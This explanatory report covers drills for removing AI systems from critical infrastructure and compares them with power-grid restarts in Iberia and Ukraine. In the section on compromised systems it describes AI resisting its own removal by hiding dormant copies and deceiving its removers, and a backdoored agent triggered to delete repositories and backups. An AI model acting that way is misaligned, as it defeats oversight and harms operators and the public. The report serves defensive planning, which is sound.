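# Rehearsing the emergency shutdown and replacement of AI systems in critical infrastructure

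## What shutting down and replacing an AI system involves

Critical infrastructure means the services whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, payments, health care and communications. The organisations that run these services now use AI systems for some of the work, and they may one day have to remove one at short notice. The system might be misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its operators did not intend, or compromised, meaning an attacker has altered it or can direct it. The reason for removing it may also have little to do with a fault, as when the Pentagon removed Anthropic's model Claude in 2026.

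Removal is the process of stopping an AI system, running the service without it and putting a replacement into use. A kill switch, a control that stops an automated system immediately, performs only the first of these steps. Some laws now require one. Operators rehearse all or part of a removal in drills, which are more useful the more closely they resemble the real process.

### What depends on the system

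How much removing an AI system disrupts a service depends on the job the system was doing. If a hospital's AI system only suggests which patients nurses should see first, the nurses can still sort patients without it, though probably more slowly. If a bank's AI system drafts a verdict on each suspicious payment for an analyst to approve, the bank will have hired enough analysts to check drafts, and perhaps far fewer than it would need to investigate every payment from scratch. A system that acts alone, such as one that adjusts the output of a grid battery every few seconds, may have no staff backing it up. If it is shut down, another controller has to take over almost at once, or the battery has to disconnect.

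These arrangements are hard to tell apart in practice. An analyst who approves four hundred drafts a day is hardly reviewing them, and the bank may be closer to running an autonomous system than its procedures suggest. The AI's permissions are a better guide to its role than job descriptions are. In *Was AI Used in the Record 8.4 Trillion Won Withdrawal?*, a column in the South Korean press, the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) points out that an error by an AI that only answers questions has quite different consequences from an error by one that searches company files, sends email and operates the payment system. Lee advises firms to separate permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. A firm that has done this also has a rough list of the connections it must cut in an emergency.

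### The steps of a removal

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to an AI system outside human control into detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat, and recovery. This sequence closely follows the standard American guidance on computer-security incidents. Gruetzemacher is writing about catastrophes, but the same order applies to a single bank or hospital, which must also keep its service running throughout.

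First, someone has to detect the problem. A system that has merely failed often produces error messages or stops responding, while a misaligned or compromised one may keep doing its visible job well.

Somebody then has to decide to stop the system, usually on incomplete evidence, knowing that stopping it will do immediate harm and only guessing at the harm from waiting. For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit-breakers, which are automatic interventions that operators set up beforehand and can reset quickly, like trading halts on a stock exchange. For a system that works to undermine its operators, Gruetzemacher proposes slower measures that people authorise deliberately, escalate if necessary and keep in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Gruetzemacher also argues that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown when they know that the resulting harm will be manageable.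 This seems right, and it is a good reason to hold drills, because an operator that has never run a day without its AI has little basis for judging whether the harm would be manageable.

The next step is to isolate the system. Halting the program that runs the model is not enough, because copies may be running on other servers, the system's passwords and access tokens still work, tasks it has scheduled will still start, and connected tools may keep carrying out instructions already in their queues. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by operating other software), recommends that responders revoke the agent's credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queues and take snapshots of the environments it runs in. Responders should also preserve its logs, conversation history and memory for investigators. Because agents can start other agents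 that inherit their permissions, *MI9* (2025), a design for controlling agents while they run, extends revocation from a parent agent to its subagents.

*MI9* also favours correcting an agent over terminating it, because an abrupt shutdown may corrupt the agent's state or set off unexpected recovery behaviour. This is sensible when an agent is stuck in a faulty plan. But if an attacker controls the agent, correcting it prolongs the attacker's access, and the operator may do better to shut the agent down and risk corrupting its state.

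When the AI is off, a fallback keeps the service running, whether that is staff, older software or a second model. Rollback, a return to an earlier version of the same system, is quick and works when the latest update caused the fault. But it restores the problem if an attacker got in before the earlier version was saved, or if the system's aims were wrong from the beginning. A second model has a similar weakness to the extent that it shares data, tools or a supplier with the model it replaces.

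While the fallback runs, staff have to do a look-back review, rechecking the decisions the system made while it may have been misaligned or compromised. These could be payments it cleared and accounts it opened at a bank, or maintenance it postponed at a power company. The review needs a starting date, but often nobody knows when the problem began.

Finally, the operator validates a replacement, moves the work over to it and returns to normal. *SoK* recommends turning the incident into tests that any later version must pass. A cautious operator would also give the replacement a small share of the work first and keep the fallback staffed for a while. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on whether open agent systems deserve trust, argues that operators should specify how recovery will work when they deploy a system. It also argues that buyers should judge a platform partly by how well it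 supports revocation, repair and an acceptable recovery time.

### Why a compromised system is harder to remove than a failed one

Engineers replacing a misaligned or compromised AI system have to consider whether its logs are genuine and whether it has interfered with its replacement. They do not normally face these questions when they replace a failed pump.

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives a compact description of the problem. Write $a$ for the system's action, $x$ for its current input, $e$ for its surroundings (retrieved documents, tool descriptions), $m$ for its stored memory, $h$ for the software that connects the model to its tools, and $\theta$ for the model's own parameters. Let $s$ stand for $x$, $e$, $m$ and $h$ taken together, and let $T(s)$ equal 1 when a hidden trigger is present and 0 when it is not. The probability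 that a system with a backdoor takes action $a$ is then

$$P_{\theta}(a \mid s) = T(s)\,M(a \mid s) + \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\,B(a \mid s),$$

where $M$ is the malicious pattern of behaviour and $B$ the harmless one. The trigger may be a phrase, a date, a combination of topics or a particular set of permissions. Until the trigger occurs, the system acts just like a healthy one, so months of good service are weak evidence that it is clean. The same goes for tests on a replacement if the tests never happen to hit the trigger.

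The formula also shows that the fault can be outside the model. An attacker can leave $\theta$ unchanged and plant the condition in the memory, the documents or the connecting software. An operator that replaces only the model then discards a sound component and leaves the planted condition in place. Matsuoka illustrates this with an invented company that runs the same agent on laptops, test servers and cloud accounts. A shared memory record contains a dormant rule, which a routine-looking email activates months later. The agent then forwards the email and deletes every repository and backup within reach. Deleting the email leaves the rule in memory. Restoring from backup may bring the rule back, and may be impossible if the agent has deleted the backups.

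Cleaning one class of agents at a time may not work either. Matsuoka gives an example, with made-up numbers, of two classes that could not sustain an infection separately, because each infected agent infects on average fewer than one other of its own class. When the classes can infect each other, the overall reproduction number (the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of infection rates) is 1.092. Early spread sustains itself when this number is above one. Isolating the agents from outside and limiting what they can store lowers it to 0.381.

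Damaged records are, I think it is fair to say, the most awkward part for anyone running a look-back review.

Any such review works from a list of what the system touched. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, observes that a rollback can cover only the copies, summaries and downstream agents that investigators have found. Investigators find these largely through the system's logs, so the list is also suspect if the system, or whoever directed it, could edit those logs. *SoK* recommends tamper-evident logs partly for this reason, but an operator has to install them before the incident.

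A misaligned system might also work against its own removal. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might have left dormant copies on other devices, might deceive or persuade the people removing it, or might restart once they relax containment. If they lift containment before neutralising the threat, they will have to contain it again. The evidence for these risks is weaker than the evidence for ordinary hacking. Gruetzemacher relies on research in which AI systems schemed or resisted shutdown. Matsuoka, reviewing sources up to 5 August 2026, found no public case that went all the way from dormant implant to mass destruction, although researchers had demonstrated the individual steps.

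### The AI tool in the Binance theft

A compromise can spread far beyond the AI tool that contributed to it. In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly by going through one of the exchange's own AI tools.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attack began in June, when an engineer on Binance's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned what the engineer did and who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they posed as recruiters and got a second engineer to download a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers'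 systems. *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that they found a token there that let them deploy software. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to start the theft.

Switching off the AI tool on 29 October would have achieved very little, because its role had ended on the 20th and the token worked without it.

Binance had similar difficulty stopping the theft. The first transfers occurred between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC, and Binance moved to suspend withdrawals, but The Jerusalem Post's *Binance: Hackers used fake job interview* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that this alone could not stop every unauthorised movement. According to Radar Digital, the attackers had used an Ethereum mechanism that lets an account delegate some of its rights to a program, so they could move assets without going through the normal withdrawal system.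 No single key could cancel the delegations at once, and Binance had to work out a special procedure for revoking them. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56, and Binance finished revoking the delegation on one of the wallets at 00:10.

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the victim's AI tool was the only new thing about the attack (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, 2026). He said the rest was a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, and that "none of it required a model". The published sequence of events supports him, and suggests that removing a hijacked AI system is largely ordinary security work on credentials and permissions. The tool still mattered, since Binance thought it necessary to rebuild it along with the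 affected wallet systems. Binance also replaced devices and revoked credentials. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) also reports that the company rebuilt systems and decommissioned credentials. Binance's findings are preliminary, and outside experts are to review them.

Segal also points out that an employee who suspects a job interview has infected a work laptop must admit to having looked for another job in order to report it. Segal does not claim that this happened at Binance, but any firm whose plan depends on prompt reporting should take this incentive to stay quiet into account.

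### Two clocks

An operator planning a removal has two time limits to meet. One is a disruption clock. If $D$ is the longest disruption the service can bear, then

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{isolate}} + t_{\text{fall back}} < D.$$

UK financial firms have to set a figure of this sort, called an impact tolerance, for their important services. Disruption has to include wrong service as well as absent service, since a payment system that pays the wrong people isn't working properly. The measured length of a disruption therefore depends heavily on the starting point. Binance completed that revocation four hours and five minutes after the first stolen transfer, but more than nine days after the AI tool was hijacked.

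The other is a fallback clock, which starts when the fallback takes over. If the fallback can hold for a time $H$, then

$$H > t_{\text{validate}} + t_{\text{switch over}},$$

where validation includes as much of the look-back review as the operator needs in order to know what the replacement must not repeat. Staff on double shifts may hold for days, while an older program might hold for months if someone still maintains it.

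An operator can meet one limit but miss the other. For example, calling in every experienced employee restores a service quickly, but a week later those employees are exhausted and the backlog is growing. Managers will then feel strong pressure to turn the old system back on or to skip tests on the new one. Either would be the premature end to containment that Gruetzemacher warns about.

### From tabletop to live exercise

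The simplest drill is a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through a scenario without touching any system. It can show that two managers each think the other has the authority to order a shutdown, or that the supplier's emergency number is out of date. *SoK* recommends regular tabletops to shorten the time it takes to contain an incident. They can plausibly speed up the decision to act, but they do much less to speed up isolation, because participants don't actually revoke any permissions. Binance discovered during the theft that it had no ready procedure for revoking permissions, and participants in a tabletop could easily have missed that gap.

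More demanding drills have staff carry out the steps on a test copy of the system, which yields real timings for revoking credentials and starting the fallback. The copy rarely has all the original's connections, though, and the forgotten ones are those that cause trouble. In a live exercise, operators switch off, move or restart real equipment or software. Live exercises vary widely in difficulty, since they may involve one site during a quiet hour or the whole service on a working day. They can also harm the customers the drill is supposed to protect, which is the main argument for keeping them small.

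### Six questions to ask of a drill

The same six questions can be put to any drill, and to a real removal or failure, whatever the sector.

1. Do the operators switch off the real system? If they leave it running, they cannot find the copies, scheduled tasks and dependencies that nobody wrote down.

2. Do staff know beforehand? Advance warning takes most of the detection and decision time out of the disruption clock, and it lets managers put their best people on shift.

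3. Does the drill last as long as a real replacement would take? An afternoon's exercise tests the disruption clock and leaves the fallback clock almost untouched.

4. Does the fallback carry the full load? Ten analysts who cope with a tenth of the payments have not shown that they could cope with all of them, or that the bank could find ninety more.

5. Does anything act against the removal? In most drills the system stays off once someone turns it off. A harder test would have a team play the attacker or the misaligned system, with hidden copies, altered logs and credentials that the defenders do not know about.

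6. Do the operators put a replacement into service? Many drills end when the old system comes back, and after a real compromise the old system is the one thing the operators cannot simply turn back on.

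## Restarting a power grid from a total blackout

Grid operators rehearse for a total blackout. Mainland Spain and Portugal had one on 28 April 2025, and their operators needed until the next morning to restore the grid. The electricity sector thus has both written rules for rehearsing a complete restart and a real restart to compare them with.

A black start means restarting a power grid after a total blackout without help from neighbouring grids. The restart in Spain and Portugal was only partly a black start, because France and Morocco sent power. That help makes it harder to tell how well the two countries had prepared.

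### Starting the first power station

Most power stations need electricity before they can make any. A steam power station has to run water pumps, fans, turbine lubrication and a control room, and it normally draws this power from the grid. Nuclear stations also have to keep cooling their fuel after they shut down. Spain's nuclear regulator explains that a plant powers its own equipment from the outside grid or, at full power, from its own generator, and that emergency diesel generators start if the outside supply fails (CSN, 2026). These diesels protect the reactor but do not supply the grid. Four of Spain's seven reactors were producing about 3,500 MW just before the 2025 blackout, and for hours afterwards the grid operator had to supply them with electricity.

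A hydroelectric station is much easier to start. Falling water turns the turbine once the gates are open, and a battery or a small diesel engine can supply the little power that the gates and controls need. A diesel engine can also start some gas turbines by spinning them up.

A generator used to restart a grid must do more than start on its own. NERC's *Standard EOP-005-2* (2008), a draft from the body that writes reliability rules for the North American grid, defines a "blackstart resource" as a generating unit that can start without support from the grid, or stay energised when disconnected from it. The unit must also be able to energise a busbar (the heavy conductors that a station's lines connect to) and control frequency and voltage as well as the restoration plan requires. In 2025 several Spanish stations did not control frequency and voltage well enough.

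### Growing an island

The first running unit sends power along a chosen series of otherwise empty lines to a larger station, which uses it to run its pumps and start up. North American engineers call this route a cranking path. The larger station may take a while to start. According to the Spanish government committee that investigated the Iberian blackout, Spain's grid operator called in an extra unit shortly beforehand to help steady the voltage, but the unit needed an hour and a half to start, and the grid collapsed before it was ready.

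When an operator switches on a long high-voltage line with nothing connected at the far end, the voltage rises. This happens because a lightly loaded line produces a surplus of reactive power, the power that flows back and forth to sustain electric and magnetic fields. If the voltage goes too high, protective devices disconnect the line and the operator has to start again. Connecting some customers helps because a loaded line produces less surplus reactive power.

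But customers create a frequency problem. They arrive in blocks, since a switch at a substation usually connects a whole district, and each block slows the generators down. Let $K$ be the kinetic energy stored in the island's spinning machines in megajoules, $f_0$ the normal frequency (50 Hz in Europe) and $\Delta P$ the new block of load in megawatts. Until a generator responds, the block takes its energy from the spinning machines. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so the frequency begins to change at the rate

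$$\frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2K}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single hydro unit storing 300 megajoules feeds the island. Connecting a 5 MW block makes the frequency fall by about 0.4 Hz per second, which leaves the turbine a few seconds to let in more water. Connecting a 31 MW block makes it fall by 2.6 Hz per second, and in less than a second it passes 48 Hz, the last step of Spain's automatic load shedding. The first load that Spain's operator actually reconnected was 31 MW, at Irun on the French border. This caused no such trouble because the power came from France, so $K$ included the spinning machines of most of continental Europe.

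Operators reconnect customers in blocks matched to the generation already running, but they can't be sure how much power each block will draw. After some hours without power, a district's refrigerators and heaters all start together and draw more than usual. Its rooftop solar panels may then reconnect automatically and offset much of that load.

Under restoration plans, operators build up several of these islands in parallel and then join them. Before closing the switch between two islands, they bring both to the same voltage and frequency and wait until their cycles line up, because joining them out of step sends a violent surge through the generators. They must also agree on who controls the frequency of the combined island. The Spanish plan has seven zones, each relying on hydro stations that can start without outside power. According to the committee, operators add gas-fired generation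 and demand once an island is stable, and join islands once they are large enough.

### What the rules require

In the United States, NERC writes the standards for restoration and FERC, a federal regulator, approves them. FERC's *System Restoration Reliability Standards* (2011) approved the second versions of EOP-005, on restoring the system from black-start units, and EOP-006, on coordinating restoration between companies. NERC later submitted a third version of each.

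Under NERC standard EOP-005-3, each transmission operator must verify at least once every five years that its restoration plan works, by analysing real events, running simulations or testing. Whichever method it uses, it must show that the black-start units can supply the cranking paths and the first blocks of load. The two standards also require tests of the units, operator training and regional drills, but an operator can verify the plan as a whole with a computer model.

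Since 2014, the regulators FERC and NERC have jointly reviewed companies' restoration plans and, later, the availability and testing of black-start units, according to T&D World. It concludes that plans have to change as the grid does. Operators can easily neglect these updates because most of them will never see the event they are planning for.

NESO, which operates Britain's national electricity system, must be able to restore 60% of demand in each region within 24 hours of a nationwide or partial blackout, and all demand within five days, according to its *Electricity System Restoration Standard*. It must have the necessary capability and arrangements in place by 31 December 2026. The UK government reports that generators and consumer groups supported the standard, provided it did not put individual companies at a commercial disadvantage.

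A target of this kind is almost impossible to test directly, so NESO has to judge its readiness from smaller measures. In the consultation for its *Assurance Framework 2026–27*, NESO asked transmission network owners whether they were confident of starting at least two local restoration plans per region within two and a half hours of a declared national outage. It also asked the companies that run local networks whether a new clause in the grid's rulebook would get them to switch demand back on quickly enough.

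Less than a month before the deadline, there is little public evidence of readiness. NESO's legal director reports that the regulator, Ofgem, concluded that NESO had met expectations in the year to March 2026 and recognised progress on resilience (Morrisey, in *Reflecting on Ofgem’s assessment of NESO’s performance*). But that assessment covers the company's performance over the whole year and does not show whether 60% of demand in a region such as the north of Scotland could be restored within a day.

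### Live tests and simulations

Live tests of a grid restart mostly cover individual units. A station disconnects from the grid, lets its equipment lose power, starts from its own battery or diesel generator, and energises a busbar or perhaps a stretch of line that the grid operator has cleared for the test, without customers noticing. Operators practise the later steps, such as supplying a second station, restoring power to towns and reconnecting separately powered parts of the grid, mainly in simulators and tabletop exercises.

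Deliberately blacking out a grid to practise restarting it would do the same harm as an accidental blackout, and if the restart failed, the operators would have caused a real emergency. The Iberian blackout, for example, disrupted trains, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula. No regulator would approve that as an exercise, and it is hard to see how one could make it safe.

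A unit test does well on the first of the six questions because the machine actually starts from nothing. It does poorly on most of the others, since staff know the date, the unit carries little load and the test ends long before a restoration would.

Simulators can cover the missing steps, but only as accurately as their models describe the grid. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a presentation by the panel that Europe's association of transmission operators set up to investigate the Iberian blackout, lists many generators whose protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system's needs. Some disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed. A simulation that assumed they followed the rules would have kept those generators running. The panel also found that operators had little data on small rooftop solar systems, which makes those systems hard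 to include in a model.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 and 29 April 2025

The grid collapsed because voltage rose too fast. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, citing the panel's final report, recounts that generators in Spain began to disconnect to prevent damage from high voltage. Each disconnection removed some of the equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. The grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in roughly 78 seconds.

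Both countries' emergency schemes worked as designed but failed to stop the collapse, so even perfect monthly rehearsals of them might not have prevented it. Their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, in which frequency falls and cutting off some customers restores the balance. The government committee observes that cutting off customers may have made things worse in this case, because it reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage again.

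The restart began within minutes of the blackout. The times below are local and come from the Spanish committee and the preliminary chronology that ENTSO-E (2025) published eleven days later.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Spain and Portugal lose all power |
| 12:44 | A line from France brings voltage to the Basque Country |
| 13:04 | Morocco begins to supply the south of Spain |
| 13:07 | First customers reconnect, at Irun |
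| 13:35 | A second line from France brings voltage to Catalonia |
| 14:46 | All Spanish nuclear plants have outside power for their equipment |
| 15:14 | First thermal power station joins the Spanish grid |
| 16:11 | Portugal's first black-start plant succeeds |
| 17:26 | Portugal's second black-start plant succeeds |
| 18:36 | Spain sends power into Portugal |
| 19:53 | The Catalan and Basque islands join |
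| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid is complete |
| 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid is complete |
| 07:00 | 99.95% of Spanish demand is back |
| 14:36 | Spain ends its state of emergency |

Spain's transmission grid was fully restored three hours before nearly all customers had electricity, because local networks carry power from the grid's substations to homes. The halfway point is less certain, since the committee's summary puts it at 22:30 but its detailed chronology mentions it after an entry for 23:32. Either way, Spain was well ahead of the pace the British standard requires, and it restored power to almost everyone in eighteen and a half hours.

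Most observers thought the recovery went well. Klaus Kaschnitz, who co-led the panel, called it "quite rapid" (ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*), and the government committee notes praise for it in Spain and abroad. Operators broadly followed the planned order. They built islands, got outside power to the nuclear plants early, brought in larger stations and joined the islands together. They did this even though many of the people they needed to reach had no working telephone.

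The black-start units did less well. According to the committee, several stations legally required to start without outside power could not do so stably, and joined the grid only when power reached them from another island. This slowed the building of the skeleton network on which the rest of the restoration depended. The published version does not name the stations. Power Magazine lists the areas where attempts to build an island from local generation failed: Galicia, eastern Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia. Operators had to energise them all from neighbouring areas. Other attempts worked, and Power Peak Digest reports that eight black-start islands were running in Spain by 15:30.

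A unit that passes a reasonable test, by starting, running for an hour and feeding a short piece of line, may still become unstable when a whole town's load is connected at once. The panel also blames solar generation that operators could not control, which made the islands less stable. Solar output was high because the blackout began just after midday in sunny weather. A restart at midnight would have avoided that problem but might have met others, so a drill held at a convenient hour may miss problems that arise at other times of day.

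Portugal is the better test of a true black start, because Spain is its only neighbour and Spain had no power either. Portugal had two plants with black-start capability, and neither succeeded at the first attempt. For three hours and 38 minutes, the country had no working part of its grid to rebuild from. Two islands, or separately powered sections of the grid, were then established. They ran on their own for about an hour after the second plant started, until power reached them from Spain, which was connected to the rest of Europe's grid. ENTSO-E's chronology notes that this first connection sped up the Portuguese restoration.

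Spain also relied heavily on its neighbours. The committee names three main islands, in Catalonia, the Basque Country and the south. The first two started with power from France and the third with power from Morocco. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, calls the interconnection "crucial in the recovery process" and argues for strengthening it. Red Eléctrica has an interest in more interconnectors, but the chronology supports its view. However, the Moroccan supply cut out at 14:34, and operators had to restart the southern island when the supply returned.

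The fast Spanish recovery is weaker evidence for black-start drills than it looks. It shows that operators could follow a sensible order under pressure and make good use of a neighbouring grid that was still working. Nobody knows how long they would have taken without one, but the six failed areas suggest much longer. Comparing the recovery with Britain's target also needs care, because Great Britain connects to its neighbours only by direct-current cables, and not every such cable can energise a dead grid.

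Some of the delay arose in local networks rather than at power stations. Several local network companies could not operate their substations by remote control, even after voltage had returned and they had permission to connect customers, so they sent crews by road. The control rooms then had trouble reaching the crews, and in at least one case the national control centre had trouble reaching a local one. The panel found that the transmission operators' own voice systems kept working while those of local networks and generators failed. A drill held in the transmission operator's building, using its own telephones, would not reveal these problems.

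### The panel's recommendations

The panel wants black-start tests to be more regular and more realistic. Power Magazine reports that it recommends mandatory tests every three years, including tests of whether a unit can run an isolated section of the grid in different operating modes and with particular loads, such as hydro pumps or batteries. Digital Substation adds that significant changes to a unit's voltage regulator or protection should also trigger a test. This seems the more useful half of the proposal, because a unit that passed two years ago is effectively untested for black start if it has had new control software since.

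The panel also recommends that transmission operators, local networks and major users train together at least every three years. They would practise handovers, including who controls frequency, how quickly to add load and how to join separately powered islands. Operators and key generators should have voice and data links that last 24 hours and do not depend on public networks. Spain took about fifteen and a half hours to restore its transmission grid, so 24 hours leaves some margin for a similar restart, but not for one without help from neighbouring grids. The panel also wants clear rules for when solar generation may reconnect.

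All these recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to follow up on them. "Mandatory" tests will exist only where a national regulator requires them.

### Lessons for removing an AI system

The most useful practice to borrow from grid operators is testing one part for real when nobody can test the whole. A bank may be unable to switch off its payment-screening AI on a working day, but it can revoke one agent's credentials and see what stops, or return one team's payments to analysts for a week. The Portuguese plants show why such a test shouldn't end as soon as the fallback starts, since it may still fail afterwards. The bank learns more by giving the fallback an amount of work it may struggle to handle than by confirming that it switches on.

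It also makes sense to restart services in a fixed order after removing AI systems. A hospital that loses several AI tools at once should already have decided which services come back first and what each one needs to run. It should add work in blocks, as a grid operator adds load. The first block will be larger than normal because patients or payments will have piled up during the outage, just as the initial load on a grid is higher because refrigerators all start together when power returns.

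Lawmakers could also copy the form of the British target. "60% within 24 hours" requires a named organisation to produce a result and allows service to return in stages. A rule that only requires firms to have a removal plan does neither. But the British example shows that someone must then find measures of readiness that can be checked without causing the disaster.

A company removing an AI system may not have the outside help that grid operators got from their neighbours. If one hospital's installation fails, another hospital might lend staff or take patients. But if the fault is in a model that most hospitals use, they will all be short of staff on the same day and unable to help each other, much as Spain had no power to send to Portugal.

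The restart times are less applicable to AI systems. A blackout is obvious and nobody has to decide whether to switch anything off, so the Iberian figures include almost none of the detection and decision time that removing an AI system would require. The operators were also restarting their existing equipment, so they had no replacement to validate and no look-back review to finish before reconnecting a hydro station.

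Above all, operators restarting a grid are not dealing with a system that tries to deceive them. That day, they were missing a lot of information about rooftop solar and about substations that had stopped responding. But the committee found no sign of a cyberattack, and a crew that drove to a substation could check a switch and trust what it saw. Operators lose that assurance when an attacker has compromised the grid's controls, and the people removing a misaligned AI system may never have it.

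## Restarting a power grid whose controls are compromised

The first publicly acknowledged blackout caused by hackers happened in western Ukraine on 23 December 2015. The attackers had taken over the screens in the control rooms, but repair crews could still trust the switches in front of them. The blackout influenced a series of American drills in which a hostile team kept attacking while engineers tried to restore power.

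### Ukraine, 23 December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m., operators at Ukrainian electricity distribution companies saw cursors moving across their screens and opening circuit breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect lines at a substation. The operators could not intervene, and Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that the attackers had changed the passwords to stop them logging back in. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says in its alert *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* that the attackers hit three companies within half an hour and about 225,000 customers lost power. The American investigators interviewed staff but could not review the technical evidence themselves. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the North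 American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, also draws on malware samples and treats the attack as confirmed.

The number of substations is less certain. SANS and E-ISAC give a total of at least 27 and suspect the true number is higher. It must be higher if their figure of 30 for one company is right. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) puts the total at more than 50.

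The attackers also sabotaged the recovery. They wiped computers, cut the backup power to a control centre and disabled the devices that carried commands to the substations. Even after regaining control of a workstation, an operator could not have used it to close the breakers. The companies sent crews to close them by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

Full automation took far longer to return. When CISA's alert came out in late February 2016, all three companies were still running "under constrained operations". Idaho National Laboratory reports that the companies were still working their substations manually more than two months after the attack. In July, Sobczak and Behr described months of manual operation by companies that could not trust their own networks. None of these accounts gives an end date for manual operation.

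The disruption clock therefore stopped after six hours, but the fallback had to hold for at least two months, roughly 240 times as long.

### Working the switches by hand

The Ukrainian substations still had manual controls from the Soviet era, and the companies had people who knew where to drive and which breakers to look for, E&E News reported in 2016. The crews also had some luck. The day was unusually warm for December, so a few hours without electricity endangered fewer people. The attackers had also struck only local distribution, so the national grid was still running and the crews could reconnect substations to it without a black start.

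Whether newer grids could do the same depends on the utility. Tom Fanning, then chief executive of the American utility Southern Company, said the industry could run the grid manually because "we used to do it". But Marty Edwards, who directed the US government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier for a company with staff in one small region than for one whose staff are spread across several states.

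Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, three grid-security specialists, argued in 2015 that the most important equipment should have human operators and controls that nobody can reprogram. One of them remembered a worker who slept at the substation and changed settings when told to. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security company Tenable, called the pursuit of manual operation "a step backward" and preferred better patching and secure code. Automation does give operators a much better view of the grid in everyday operation, but patching doesn't help a company whose systems attackers have already taken over. In December 2019 Congress passed a law telling the Department of Energy to study simpler, less networked controls. Senator Risch's office (2019) says Ukraine's experience partly inspired the law.

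Hand-operated switches are also not enough for a large grid, because someone has to work out which switch to close next. DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) notes that utilities without their control software may spend weeks modelling tens of thousands of points on the grid from incomplete data. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have since written a prototype that does this in seconds or minutes on a laptop.

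### DARPA's test grid on Plum Island

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set up a programme called RADICS (Rapid Attack Detection, Isolation and Characterization Systems) to develop tools for restarting a grid during a cyberattack. The aim was for engineers to be able to restore power within seven days of an attack that utilities could not recover from on their own. The programme ran until December 2020 and cost $118 million over five years, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *What Happens When Russian Hackers Come for the Electrical Grid*.

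Walter Weiss, who took over RADICS in 2017, made two decisions that shaped the drills. He told Breaking Defense (*DARPA's Rapid Power Grid Restoration Tech Goes Live*, 2021) that researchers had been debating how much of the grid they could assume would survive. He had them assume a black start instead, because he thought an attacker would target whatever the recovery plan depended on. He was also frustrated by incomplete laboratory simulations and concluded that buying real grid equipment would be more useful and more cost-effective.

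DARPA ran seven exercises. The first two took place in laboratories, according to Defense One (2018), and the other five on Plum Island, a restricted government site off Long Island, New York. The best documented is Liberty Eclipse, held from 1 to 7 November 2018 with more than 100 grid and cybersecurity specialists. Reporters were allowed to watch some of it.

The organisers built a small grid with live 13.2-kilovolt lines and no connection to the public grid. A participant quoted by Sophos counted 18 substations, two control centres and two sources of generation, divided between two fictional utilities. In the scenario, large parts of the American grid had been down for a month and the backup batteries were flat. *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) reports that Utility B had orders from the Energy Secretary to keep one derelict laboratory, Building 257,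 supplied at all costs. Inflatable figures driven by electric fans danced above the building for as long as it had power. Utility A had to start a generator, extend power from substation to substation and join its system to Utility B's.

Like the Ukrainians, Utility B began by distrusting its computers and sending workers out to flip switches. That restored power to Building 257, but the attacking team kept attacking. On the sixth day the organisers released a data-wiping attack that forced participants to rebuild much of their network configuration. On the last day another attack tripped all seven low-voltage substations at once, and the software developer Stan McHann told Newman (2018) that the team had to start over.

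False information hindered crews as much as the loss of power did. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that across the exercises, attackers made closed breakers appear open and disabled an online tool that operators used to check their equipment. Crews also wasted time on a device that looked dead because someone had turned down its screen. In one exercise, the grid collapsed again moments after the defenders had fully restored it.

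The defenders responded by removing malware from each substation before connecting it to the others, which is slow. Each section added during a restart normally makes the grid stronger, but here it could also let the attacker back in. Brian Lynn, a trainer at the American grid operator PJM who advised DARPA, compared the work to repairing hurricane damage with the hurricane still overhead.

CyberScoop's *Mock grid, real threats* reports that researchers defending the grid also sometimes mistook its normal activity for an intrusion. Staff who have just shut down a suspect AI system will probably make the same mistake and blame it for unrelated problems, such as odd payments or failed logins.

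Many of the early difficulties were interpersonal. Experienced grid operators arrived expecting the security specialists to keep out of their way, and neither group understood the other's vocabulary. The two groups worked together more closely as the exercises went on. By the last exercise, in October 2020, there were three fictional utilities, and staff from real utilities and the National Guard, not the researchers, operated the new tools.

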